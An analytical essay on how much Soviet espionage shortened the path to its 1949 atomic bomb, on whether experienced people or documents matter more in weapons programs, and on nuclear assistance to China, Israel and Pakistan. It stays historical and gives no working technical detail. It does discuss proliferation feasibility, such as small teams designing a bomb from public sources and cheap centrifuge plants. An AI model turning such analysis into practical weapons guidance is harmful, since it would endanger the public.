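American forecasts look like a better guide to when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without espionage, because the forecasters ignored espionage. Using them this way would credit the spies with the difference between the forecast and actual dates. Gordin writes that none of the forecasters explicitly allowed for espionage, and that even Groves, who knew the most about Soviet spying, seems not to have considered it. Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that CIA analysts still believed in July 1950 that the Soviet Union had gained nothing from spying on the Manhattan Project.

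The table does this for six forecasts, using dates from Gordin and Steury.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected Soviet bomb | How early the test came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | Late 1947 | Almost 2 years late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | Almost 1.5 years |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | 1951 | About 2 years |
| Leo Szilard, a Manhattan Project physicist | October 1945 | Late 1951 | About 2 years |
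| CIA | July 1948 | Mid-1953 (most probable) | Almost 4 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years |

These gaps between forecast and test do not measure the effect of espionage, since they would imply that it delayed the bomb by almost two years on one forecast and brought it forward by sixteen on another. The forecasters were not all predicting the same event. Vandenberg wrote of how soon Russia could "work out this atom science", which may not have meant a finished bomb, and Gordin points out that forecasters rarely specified whether they meant a reactor, a test or an arsenal. Many also kept giving "five years" as their forecast as time passed. On August 24, 1949, five days before the test, the CIA repeated its estimate that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in mid-1953.

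Groves's later opinion is the best evidence against this method. His forecast to the Senate was wrong by at least 11 years, yet he thought Fuchs had saved the Soviet Union only about one, so he must have attributed the other ten or more to something else. Oppenheimer had expected in 1948 that a Soviet bomb was a long way off, which he later called "a bad guess", and he also thought Fuchs had saved no more than a year. Laurence may have mistakenly attributed his whole forecast error to Fuchs. In November 1948, he predicted that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in about four years. The test came about three years earlier than he predicted, and he estimated that Fuchs had saved at least three years.

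Much of the rest of the error came from underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. CIA analysts relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed too little uranium for a large Soviet program. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, and the shipments could have supported up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts rejected this evidence of a larger uranium supply and kept to the geological figures.

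In June 1947, the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had at most a small pilot reactor, like the American one of December 1942. At the American pace, it would need another 31 months to build a bomb, so they put the earliest possible date at January 1950. But Kurchatov's reactor had started in December 1946. With that start date, the same calculation could have given them almost the exact date of the test, in the summer of 1949, without allowing for espionage.

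This shows that a forecast can miss by months or years for reasons unrelated to spying. Espionage may still have saved the Soviet Union time, since without spies it might have fallen behind the American pace.

The forecasters also misjudged Soviet industry and Stalin's priorities. Groves concluded that the Soviet economy, wrecked by the war, could not support such a large project. Gordin argues that Stalin could force it to by taking resources from a poor civilian population without fear of unrest and by removing factories from Central and Eastern Europe. Groves was right about the obstacles, but he underestimated how much Stalin was willing to sacrifice to overcome them.

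### What set the date of the first bomb

The best case that espionage saved little time starts from the plutonium schedule. The large production reactor started in June 1948. The plant that separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel received its first delivery on December 22 and produced its first few grams of metal by the end of March 1949. According to Reed and Kramish, there was enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of June, and deliveries continued into August. The Soviet Union tested the bomb on August 29. The plutonium supply therefore set the date of the test, and the reactor that made the plutonium had needed uranium, which the country had been short of for years.

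Documents could do little to solve either problem. Barkovsky admitted that it was almost impossible to steal the practical details of separating plutonium, working the metal and manufacturing a weapon, even though Soviet intelligence had contacts at Hanford and Oak Ridge. The first separation process purified the plutonium more than a thousand times less effectively than its designers had predicted, and chemists had to redevelop it. Wellerstein likewise says that the Soviet Union had to work out for itself most of how to produce fissile material.

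If plutonium set the date of the first Soviet test, the stolen bomb design saved time only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished their own after the summer of 1949. One way to test this is to look at the warning that plutonium would not work in a gun-type weapon. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), a set of reviews of Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*, calls this warning the most valuable information that Fuchs and Hall supplied.

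Los Alamos needed about a year to test an implosion bomb after discovering this problem in 1944. If Soviet physicists would have discovered the problem themselves in early 1947, using traces of plutonium from their experimental reactor, then the warning saved no time. They could have spent two years on implosion, twice as long as the Americans, and still have been ready before the plutonium was.

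Now suppose they had discovered it only when the production plant delivered its first plutonium in December 1948. Another year of work would have delayed the test until about the beginning of 1950, and two years until about the beginning of 1951. The warning would then have saved 4 to 16 months, or more if the work had taken longer than two years.

The argument that espionage saved little time is weaker where it assumes that espionage could not help the Soviet Union obtain uranium and plutonium. Kurchatov learned from intelligence that some fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down as they build up. The production reactor had enough margin to overcome this effect when it started. If Soviet scientists had discovered the problem only after startup, it could have stopped the project's most important machine when the country had little uranium to spare. Intelligence also helped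 Soviet teams find the captured German uranium, though this information was about where to look, not how to build a bomb.

The strongest argument for a large saving is that the stolen documents let the Soviet Union skip approaches that would have failed and start its plants before its own scientists had settled the science. Designers began work on the production reactor in the spring of 1945. The government decided to build the plutonium complex on April 25, 1946, eight months before an experimental reactor produced the first Soviet chain reaction. A more cautious government would have waited for that reactor to work, losing about 8 months if it delayed only the decision to build, and possibly about 20 if it also delayed the design.

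Much of the confidence, however, came from public information. Hiroshima and Nagasaki proved that atomic bombs worked, and the Smyth Report described the general route to building them. Soviet planners in 1946 could know without espionage that a large reactor could produce plutonium for a bomb, although those who began the design in the spring of 1945 did not yet have this public evidence. A government in a hurry can also start early without being sure, as the Americans had done.

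Avoiding dead ends also saved Soviet scientists less time than it might have, because they checked the stolen material before trusting it. Schweber and colleagues describe separate teams that worked in parallel to confirm it. But checking an answer is usually quicker than finding one, and the scientists themselves admitted that the intelligence had kept them from dead ends.

Some Soviet physicists doubted that copying saved anything. In November 1945, Peter Kapitsa, the most eminent of them, complained to Stalin that the project was repeating everything the Americans had done instead of finding its own way. He called the American way "very long and expensive". He may have been right about the cost, but a new method could have failed, and Khariton preferred a bomb he knew would work.

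A delay in designing the bomb might not have added to the delay from waiting to build the plants. If physicists had discovered the plutonium problem with their experimental reactor, they could have solved it while the plants were under construction. If they had needed plutonium from the production plant to discover it, a late plant would also have meant a late start on the right design. Espionage could therefore have saved anywhere from no time to three years. The upper figure combines 20 months for the plant with 16 for the design, which would have moved the test to August 1952.

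The range of zero to three years covers almost every published estimate, so the bottleneck alone cannot settle the question. But both ends depend on unlikely assumptions. Espionage saved no time only if Soviet physicists would have solved every problem before the plutonium arrived and made no serious mistakes in the reactor. It saved three years only if a dictatorship in a hurry would have waited for experimental results, even after Hiroshima had shown that a bomb could work, and its designers would also have been slow. One to two years is a reasonable estimate, though I would not rule out a saving of only several months.

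### Did intelligence also change when the project began?

Espionage could also have helped by getting the Soviet government to start sooner. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that information about German work on a bomb reached Stalin in 1942. The physicist Abram Ioffe then drafted the order that restarted Soviet uranium research that September. Intelligence therefore had a part in starting the small wartime project.

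The Soviet crash program of 1945 followed the bombing of Hiroshima, which Stalin would have learned of without spies, so espionage did not produce it. The government had not acted even when Soviet agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb around July 10 of that year.

The wartime project gave the crash program a head start. By August 1945, the Soviet Union had a laboratory, a leader and a group of physicists who had worked on reactors for more than two years. Without intelligence, Kurchatov might have spent the war protecting ships and submarines from mines, as he had been doing before his appointment. The government would then have had to assemble a team from the beginning.

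The laboratory's head start probably saved months rather than years. The laboratory was small, its practical work had stalled for lack of uranium, and Stalin could have quickly ordered the same physicists to Moscow after Hiroshima. Any benefit is already included in the time saved, because without the head start the work after the decree would have taken more than four years.

### How much of the catch-up time the theft removed

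The Soviet Union took four years to catch up, counting from Stalin's decree of August 1945. If espionage saved one year, the project would have taken five years without it, so the theft shortened the catch-up time by 20 percent. If espionage saved two years, the project would have taken six without it, and the theft shortened the catch-up time by 33 percent.

| Time saved (years) | Catch-up time without espionage (years) | Share removed | Share left |
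|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 11% | 89% |
| 1 | 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 3 | 7 | 43% | 57% |

The saving should be divided by the time the program would have taken without espionage, not by the actual four years, which espionage had already shortened. Dividing a saving of one to two years by four gives 25 to 50 percent, which is too high.

If we instead count from Stalin's order of September 1942, the program took seven years, and a saving of one to two years falls to about 13 to 22 percent of the time it would otherwise have taken.

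Even if espionage saved three years, Khariton's upper figure, the Soviet Union still took more than half the time it would have needed to catch up alone. Only Laurence's estimate of ten years would mean that espionage removed most of that time (71 percent). It would also mean that the Soviet Union could not have built a bomb alone until 1959, which is very hard to believe of a country that tested its own fission design in 1951 and its own hydrogen bomb design in 1953.

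The time the Soviet Union still needed after receiving the design is easier to establish than the percentages, because measuring it doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the spies. Fuchs supplied his detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its copy four years and two months later.

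## Do experienced people save more time than documents?

The Soviet project had Fuchs's documents, but none of its scientists had helped build a nuclear weapon before. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that such experience is crucial and that documents cannot convey it. They conclude that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. Later generations would still have the documents but would have to reinvent much of what the documents describe.

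If this is right, a country with good documents should still need years of work, and experienced people should shorten that work a great deal. The closest tests are Britain and the American laboratory at Livermore. Britain had few of the papers from Los Alamos, but some of its scientists had worked there. Livermore had the papers but few people who had designed a bomb.

### What designers could not write down

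MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and Livermore. These laboratories had worked hard to make their knowledge explicit. They simulated explosions with programs of up to a million lines, on some of the fastest computers in the world.

The designers said this was not enough. One thought the programs explained 95 percent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes only half. The laboratories did not use a new program until it could reproduce the results of earlier tests, and designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They filled the gaps with what they called judgment, a feeling for which results to trust and which small changes would affect the weapon. One designer tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook and failed.

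New designers developed judgment by working beside older ones. Even a recruit with a good background in physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One interviewee said the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s and had never had more than eighty.

Manufacturing also required judgment, because weapon parts pick up nicks and scratches and someone has to decide whether they matter. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers answered 150 to 200 such questions a month for each type of weapon. One source told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee an identical copy.

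These witnesses had an interest in the answer, because the laboratories were resisting a ban on nuclear tests at the time, and the claim that only people with test experience can vouch for a weapon is an argument against a ban. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this and seem to answer it well. They say that the few laboratory members who favored a ban did not deny the importance of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their own programs.

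A more serious problem is that most of the interviewees had worked only on advanced weapons. The laboratories had made these as small and light as they could, and they can fail if something is slightly wrong. The physics of a larger, simpler bomb is "quite forgiving", as one source put it. Ten years therefore cannot be how long it takes to learn to build a first bomb. Nobody at wartime Los Alamos had designed a nuclear weapon before, and the laboratory produced two types in less than three years.

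In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear testing for three years. Some senior staff left the laboratories, and the younger designers came to believe their calculations. When testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected many of their weapons. The episode shows that explicit models can mislead people who never check them. But experienced designers might not have caught the error either, since it took a test to reveal it.

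### Why later programs repeated so much work

MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the countries that built the bomb later all took longer than the Manhattan Project, as far as anyone can date their programs. The well-documented programs ran into many of the same practical problems. Leaders of the later programs also kept underestimating the work. Khariton asked for 70 people for the first Soviet weapons laboratory, and an official asked why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. In November 1944, British planners expected a postwar research establishment of fewer than 400 people for both reactors and weapons. By the start of 1952, the British program had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

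Repeated work is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge than it looks, because scientists repeat experiments for other reasons too. Soviet physicists did it partly because they did not trust the stolen figures. The British had to repeat some experiments because they had left the numerical results at Los Alamos. A few pages of measurements would have made those repeats unnecessary, so they show the value of documents. The best evidence for tacit knowledge comes from tasks where the builders knew what they wanted to make and still could not make it properly. Britain had several such tasks, including casting explosive parts, which shrank unevenly in their molds whatever method the workers tried.

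MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that the first tests also count against the strongest version of the argument. When they wrote, every other country's first test seemed to have succeeded. Dennis expects a program without tacit knowledge to fail more often in its early stages, and such failures may well have happened in laboratories and workshops, where outsiders would not have seen them. But teams that had never built a nuclear weapon learned enough from other experiments to make their first one work, so inexperience delayed them but did not stop them.

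### Britain had the people

British scientists played a large part in the American project. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote an influential memorandum on the bomb in 1940, and more than twenty members of a British mission later worked at Los Alamos. Some were central to the project's success. Geoffrey Taylor, an expert on fluid flow, gave the Americans much of their physical understanding of implosion, which they had approached too mathematically.

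The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this cooperation. When Britain began its own bomb project the next year, it decided to copy the American plutonium bomb. The former Los Alamos scientists had left their written records in America, so they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs, whom nobody yet suspected, was especially useful. He remembered the work very well because he had been reporting it to the Soviet Union, and unlike his colleagues he had taken papers with him.

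Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952. The table compares its program with three others, using MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | What the designers had from earlier programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen documents |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Scientists from Los Alamos and a manual written from memory |
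| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design or experienced designers |

Britain took six years if counted from 1946, when it lost access to American work. On either count, the country with experienced people took longer than the one with documents. France took about as long as Britain. It had neither documents nor experienced people, although some French scientists had worked on producing material for the Manhattan Project.

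These comparisons don't show that the experienced people were useless, because the programs differed in other ways. The Soviet bomb had first claim on the country's resources, and far more people worked on it than on the British one. Other British government departments had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff. Britain also had less to spend on producing fissile material. France may look faster than it was, because a country with a civil nuclear program can do some of the work before it decides to build a bomb.

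It is hard to tell whether design or material held Britain up, because in the last year before the test the team was still solving problems with the design, the assembly and the supply of plutonium. William Penney, who led the weapons work, changed the central part of the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in mid-1951. Trials with conventional explosives gave the team confidence in the result only in the summer of 1952, a few months before the test.

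The British chose to do some of this work. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted to finish the assembly in flight, but worried that this might start a chain reaction, so they changed the design. A team under more pressure might have accepted the danger and kept the American design. The British also had to wait for plutonium anyway, so they could make changes that would otherwise have delayed the test.

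The British case is more informative about what experienced people can bring with them. The Los Alamos veterans could list the bomb's components and explain clearly how it worked, but each had done only part of the job. The British mission had twenty talented people, less than 1 percent of the size of Los Alamos's technical staff at the end of the war, and they could not bring home the whole laboratory's skills. None of them had learned much about working with plutonium metal, for example, so Britain had to develop those methods itself.

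Much of what experienced people brought was explicit knowledge. A scientist who writes down a design from memory provides the same information as a document, probably less accurately. Fuchs described the same bomb to both Britain and the Soviet Union. Britain could also ask him questions until his arrest in early 1950, which must have saved some effort. But he was a theoretical physicist, and most of the problems that took Britain longest were in engineering and metallurgy.

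We therefore can't use the British program to estimate how many years experienced people save. It does show that a small group of them is not enough to make the work easy, even when the group includes some of the best people from the original project.

### Livermore had the documents

Livermore is a better test of design knowledge because the United States already had fissile material for it to use. The laboratory opened in September 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos. Staff with the right security clearance could see Los Alamos's diagrams and data, and Los Alamos gave them some technical help, but poor relations between the two laboratories sometimes made working together in person difficult. Few people at Livermore had designed a nuclear weapon. Its core was a group of about forty from the University of California at Berkeley, about half of them recent physics PhDs.

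Livermore's first two tests, on March 31 and April 11, 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the test tower standing. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore did not have a successful test until March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Dennis uses the case to show how hard weapons work is for capable people who have every document but little experience. He also attributes part of the trouble to Livermore's wish to make weapons completely different from Los Alamos's. The first two devices used a form of uranium that Los Alamos did not use, because the designers hoped it would allow smaller bombs.

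Los Alamos's documents described bombs that worked, but Livermore tested different designs, so its failures don't show whether it could have copied a working bomb from the documents. Nobody knows whether it could have done so in 1953, though it seems likely, since the Soviet Union had copied one with far fewer documents. An experienced designer might have warned Livermore against its first ideas. But experienced laboratories also have failures when they try something new, and most foreign programs had a failed test at some point after their first success.

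Livermore ran its first test only seven months after it opened, a risk it could take because it had more material and could try again. A country with enough plutonium for only one bomb would have spent much longer on calculations and experiments before using it. Livermore's two and a half years are therefore best read as the time a new laboratory needed to learn to design unfamiliar weapons when it was given the material and allowed to fail. Simply copying an existing design should take less time.

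### How far three physicists got with a library

Livermore's test with three inexperienced physicists and public sources points the other way. The laboratory ran the test, called the Nth Country Experiment, from 1964 to 1967. The government wanted to know whether a few capable physicists could give a small country a credible weapon.

The three began in a university library, where they found a lot of useful material in publications from Atoms for Peace, an American program of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology. They could not run every experiment themselves, so when they wanted a test, they described it in detail on paper and passed it through an intermediary to experienced weapon designers whose names they did not know. The designers worked out what would have happened and sent back the result.

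After three years of part-time work, the physicists handed in a design. They lectured government agencies about it before a Livermore designer told them it would have worked. Nautilus reports that the explosion would have been of the same order of magnitude as the one at Hiroshima.

Three people working part-time for three years put in less than nine person-years of labor. The British program had more than 1,000 people working on weapons at the start of 1952. The difference is very large, even allowing for Britain's need for a bomb it could drop from an aircraft. Finding a design that would work on paper takes very little of the effort in a weapons program.

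The experiment is strong evidence that outsiders can get that far without experienced colleagues, though it was a little easier than the real task. Experts answered the physicists' questions about tests, so they never lost months to a faulty instrument or a badly made part. They also knew that a bomb was possible, which one of them described as their big advantage over the Manhattan Project scientists. And they never had to make the weapon, which MacKenzie and Spinardi consider the source of most of the difficulty.

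In the 1970s, Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued that someone who obtained fissile material could make a crude weapon using ordinary tools and public knowledge. Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, dismissed this as a myth. In a more cautious analysis he later co-wrote, Taylor still considered a crude bomb possible but said it would take a team with expertise in several fields. He added that the work would probably go badly without people who had practical experience of the techniques involved.

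No one is known to have tried it, so the dispute remains open. Mackenzie and Spinardi accept that people prepared to take shortcuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly, and they think South Africa did this to some extent. Most governments have wanted more than a crude device. They treated their first bomb as a step toward an arsenal, and spent some of the time it took on measurements and methods they would need later.

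### Small teams and centrifuges

Producing fissile material is the largest part of a program, so it matters more whether experience is essential there. The Soviet attempt at gaseous diffusion suggests that it is, since the Soviets had good intelligence and still needed about eight years of work. But the need for experience seems to depend on the type of machine used.

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a nuclear engineer at MIT, argues that nearly every country could build the basic type developed in the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could stop. He bases this on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that he examined 21 programs and considers it "misguided" to think that most countries need imported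 equipment.

*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year. The plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, a tiny fraction of what the United States spent on Oak Ridge.

If Kemp is right, a country can acquire the necessary tacit knowledge by itself, and stopping foreign experts from traveling will not prevent it from enriching uranium. His argument is less informative about time saved, because a country that succeeded alone might have finished sooner with an experienced centrifuge builder on its staff. A country working without foreign help can also start with some tacit knowledge, since good machinists and engineers already have many of the skills.

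Iran is one of the few cases with an estimate of the time lost. Its engineers had the materials and plenty of information, yet many of their centrifuges broke apart, and at first nobody knew why. The cause was simply poor cleanliness during assembly. Carrigan estimates that Iran lost a number of machines and probably weeks of work before its engineers found the problem.

Carrigan presents this as an example of tacit knowledge, but the missing instruction would have fitted in one sentence. Whoever wrote Iran's technical information had either not thought of it or considered it too obvious to mention. Much of what people call tacit knowledge could probably be written down too. An experienced person or a better manual could have corrected the mistake on the first day. A fully tacit skill, such as a good machinist's touch, takes longer to replace because no manual can teach it.

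A plant has many such problems, so delays of weeks add up if the engineers meet them one after another. More complicated technology gives them more problems to solve. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding found that countries had to cooperate closely to transfer complex nuclear safety technology, which also suggests that documents are least adequate for complicated systems.

The need for experienced people can fall over time. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, a particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence's group invented at Berkeley in the 1930s. The group published many papers on it, but laboratories elsewhere could not build one without someone who had already done so. When the physicist Merle Tuve wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate. Today a company can buy a particle accelerator and train its staff to use it, because the manufacturer has built the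 old skill into the machine.

### How much time experience is worth

If experienced people saved many years, governments should have been eager to hire them. Governments had an unusual opportunity to do so after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and many of its weapons scientists lost their jobs. Libya, North Korea and Pakistan all had nuclear programs at the time. American officials expected large numbers of scientists to leave for such countries, but according to Carrigan, they never did.

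This is weak evidence that foreign experts are less valuable than people assume, because the United States was paying some of the senior scientists to stay at home, and a secret program may not trust a foreigner. Iran does appear to have hired a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach its engineers one specialized technology, as Dennis recounts from a 2011 report by international inspectors. Governments have more often sent their own people abroad to learn. Five heads of South African laboratories trained at Argonne, an American nuclear laboratory. Most of what South Africans learned abroad concerned peaceful technology, but the skills gained from handling nuclear material for a reactor are also useful for a bomb.

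A country's own experience seems to help once it has built a first weapon. The United States took seven years to get from its first fission bomb to its first hydrogen bomb. China took three, the Soviet Union four and Britain five, while France took eight. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that tacit knowledge may matter less for the hydrogen bomb. But it may matter just as much, and these countries may already have had it from teams that had spent years on the first bomb. The followers had another advantage, since the Americans had lost time to doubts about whether a hydrogen bomb could work.

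MacKenzie and Spinardi decline to estimate how long it takes to design a nuclear weapon, because the time depends on urgency, money and the skills a country already has. But past programs suggest rough limits, since experienced advisers can't save more time than inexperienced people need for the whole task. Los Alamos took about a year to get from the failure of its plutonium gun to a tested implosion bomb, with exceptional staff and almost unlimited money. Livermore took two and a half years to get its first success with unfamiliar designs. A lack of experienced designers therefore probably adds between a few months and two years to the design work of a well-staffed program building a simple bomb. A poorer or less capable country could lose more time. In both cases, the extra design time delays the bomb only if design is the bottleneck.

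Experience in producing materials and running plants could be worth more because it affects the supply of fissile material. The delays in these cases range from weeks for a single mistake in Iran to several years for Soviet diffusion, but no case separates the effect of lacking skill from that of lacking people, money and materials. The most useful experts are probably those who have already run the same kind of plant. Nikolaus Riehl, who helped the Soviet Union make uranium metal, was worth more to it than another theoretical physicist would have been. Documents can provide most of the help an expert could give in choosing a method or a design, and they are much easier to move.

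## What happened to countries that were given designs, equipment and training?

Fuchs gave the Soviet Union information. Several later programs received much more from abroad, including reactors, enrichment equipment, finished uranium and instructors who stayed for years. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists twelve countries that received "sensitive nuclear assistance", defined as help with making weapons, weapons-grade material, or help with plants that could produce such material. Four of the twelve later built a weapon: China, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea.

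The table compares these four with Libya, Iraq and Iran, whose weapons programs did not produce a weapon. The last column is measured from the first year of sensitive assistance, so it leaves out earlier civilian help.

| Country | What it received | Supplier and dates | First weapon | Years from first help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Parts for enrichment and plutonium plants, training, lectures on bomb design | Soviet Union, 1957–1960 | Tested in 1964 | 7 |
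| Israel | Reactor, plutonium separation plant, training, a design | France, 1959–1965 | About 1967 | 8 |
| Pakistan | Help with plutonium separation, then a design, enriched uranium and help with enrichment; also stolen centrifuge plans | France from 1974; China, 1981–1986 | About 1990; tested in 1998 | 16 |
| North Korea | Centrifuge technology | Pakistan, from 1997 | Tested in 2006, using plutonium | 9 |
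| Libya | Centrifuge equipment, a design | Khan's network in Pakistan, from 1997 | None; gave up in 2003 | – |
| Iraq | Help with plutonium separation; centrifuge parts | Italy from 1976; a German company | None; stopped by war in 1991 | – |
| Iran | Centrifuge technology | China and Pakistan, from 1984 | None by June 2025 | – |

Even the fastest of these countries took seven years, while the Soviet Union took four with documents and France took five with no known design from abroad. But the Soviet Union and France started with more industry than China, Israel or Pakistan, so these times do not show that documents help more than plants and instructors. A more useful comparison is what each country could do with the help and what it still had to do afterwards.

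### China had to finish without its supplier

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, initially agreed in October 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. But Mao Zedong intended from the start to use this help for weapons, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a history based on Chinese and Russian archives.

In October 1957, after Mao had supported him against rivals in Moscow, Khrushchev agreed to help China with the bomb itself. The Soviet Union would sell China equipment to enrich uranium and supply the first uranium to feed into it. It would also deliver a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints. A second agreement, in September 1958, set a completion date of 1959 or 1960 for each project.

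The Soviet Union also sent many specialists. A former Chinese vice minister remembered more than 1,000 in the ministry that ran the nuclear industry, while Russian sources put the number at 640. The specialists helped choose sites, design plants, install equipment and train staff. When the chief Soviet scientist at China's nuclear research institute arrived, he found about 60 nuclear physicists. By the time he left in November 1959 there were 6,000, according to the institute's former head, though that figure probably includes other staff.

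China also had scientists trained in the West. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of Qian Sanqiang, who spent over a decade in Paris studying under the physicists Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. He returned in 1948 and founded the institute where the Soviet specialists later worked.

The Soviet Union limited its help to China. It allowed each weapons expert to lecture only on the part of a 1951 Soviet bomb he had been responsible for, and it refused to share a more advanced design. Shen and Xia also quote two Chinese scholars, Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng, who say that China received advanced technology for its research reactor but not for its gaseous diffusion plant or for the barrier that enriches the uranium inside such a plant.

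The alliance then broke down. In the summer of 1958, China shelled a Taiwanese-held island without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to think Mao was too reckless to have nuclear weapons. He decided not to deliver the model bomb, which was due by June 1959. The last Soviet nuclear advisers went home in August 1960.

The Soviets left behind plants with missing equipment and incomplete designs. The most important was the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, because China's first bomb used enriched uranium. The China Project's *The story of China's first atomic bomb* describes Chinese teams examining half-assembled Soviet machinery to see what they could use, and piecing together documents the Soviets had shredded. China had been running its own parallel program in case the help stopped, and had completed its test site in the fall of 1959.

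China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964, seven years after the weapons agreement and just over four years after the last advisers left. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, had needed about eight years to obtain highly enriched uranium by diffusion. China, though much poorer, took less than seven. This suggests that the equipment and instructors helped a great deal, although the Soviet Union was at war for the first two of its eight years.

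Soviet leaders and scientists repeatedly claimed that their help had shortened the Chinese program by at least 15 years. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects the claim, based on a study by Liu and Liu. The claim is hard to believe, since it implies that China could not have tested a bomb alone before 1979. China exploded its first hydrogen device on December 28, 1966, only two years and two months after its first atomic bomb. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, notes that none of the other four early nuclear powers took this step as quickly. (The three years given earlier are counted to China's larger test of June 1967.) The Soviet advisers had left more than six years before the 1966 test, and the Soviet government had never allowed them to teach anything beyond a 1951 bomb.

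Soviet help probably saved China a few years, mostly by training its workforce and starting its plants. Shen and Xia conclude that withdrawing it may have slowed the program considerably but came far too late to stop it.

China's missile program received more complete help. In December 1957, the Soviet Union delivered R-2 missiles, which its own forces had already retired, and arranged for 103 specialists to teach the Chinese to use them. Training began in January 1958, and about six months later, in late July, 1,357 Chinese soldiers could operate the missiles. Learning to make them took longer. Even with finished examples, manuals and instructors, China did not launch its first domestic short-range missile until November 1960, almost three years after the delivery.

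### Israel received almost everything

In 1958, Israel's nuclear program consisted of an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. France then built Israel a large reactor for producing plutonium and a plant to separate it, both at Dimona. By Kroenig's account, France also provided a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists at French nuclear sites and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. Israel therefore had help with almost every part of the work from a country that had just done it.

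France assisted Israel's nuclear weapons program from 1959 to 1965, and Israel had probably built its first weapon by 1967, according to *Exporting the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2010). Israel has never confirmed this, so the date is an estimate. If it is right, Israel needed about eight years even with French help, partly because it took time to build the reactor and the separation plant and then to run the reactor to produce plutonium. If Israel was waiting for plutonium, as the Soviet Union had been, the French design reduced the work but did not bring the first weapon forward.

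Israel was a small country with little nuclear industry. Without French help, it might have needed many more years to build its nuclear plants, or might have given up.

French help also protected Israel from interference. The United States opposed an Israeli bomb but could do little to stop the program by the time American intelligence understood how far it had gone. Kroenig argues that assistance often works this way, because a country that imports its plants can become capable of making a bomb before others organize pressure against it. The time saved includes the delays that sanctions, negotiations and attacks would have caused, as well as the engineering work avoided. Iraq and Libya lost time when outsiders attacked or exposed their programs.

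### Did stolen plans and a Chinese design speed up Pakistan?

According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, Pakistan decided to build nuclear weapons in about 1972 and worked on plutonium and enriched uranium at the same time. France began helping with a plutonium separation plant, but American pressure ended Pakistan's plutonium plans in 1978.

By then Pakistan had a second route. Abdul Qadeer Khan had stolen centrifuge plans while working as a technical translator at a Dutch, British and German enrichment facility in the Netherlands. The Washington Institute dates Pakistan's centrifuge project to his arrival home with the plans in 1976.

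Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that the stolen centrifuge plans slowed Pakistan down. Khan had taken them from Urenco, a European company that had already abandoned the design. The plans were incomplete and partly wrong, and they did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions. Pakistani engineers had been planning a simpler centrifuge, and switching to Khan's meant changing all their enrichment plans. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to develop its centrifuge, while countries developing simple centrifuges of their own took two on average.

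On those figures, the theft delayed Pakistan by four years. The real delay was probably shorter, because the two-year average comes from other countries and Pakistan might have been slower than most with any machine. Simple centrifuges also enrich less uranium each, so a plant needs more of them. Even so, the case shows that stolen information can be worse than none, because a follower may give up a modest plan that suits its abilities for a better one that it can't carry out.

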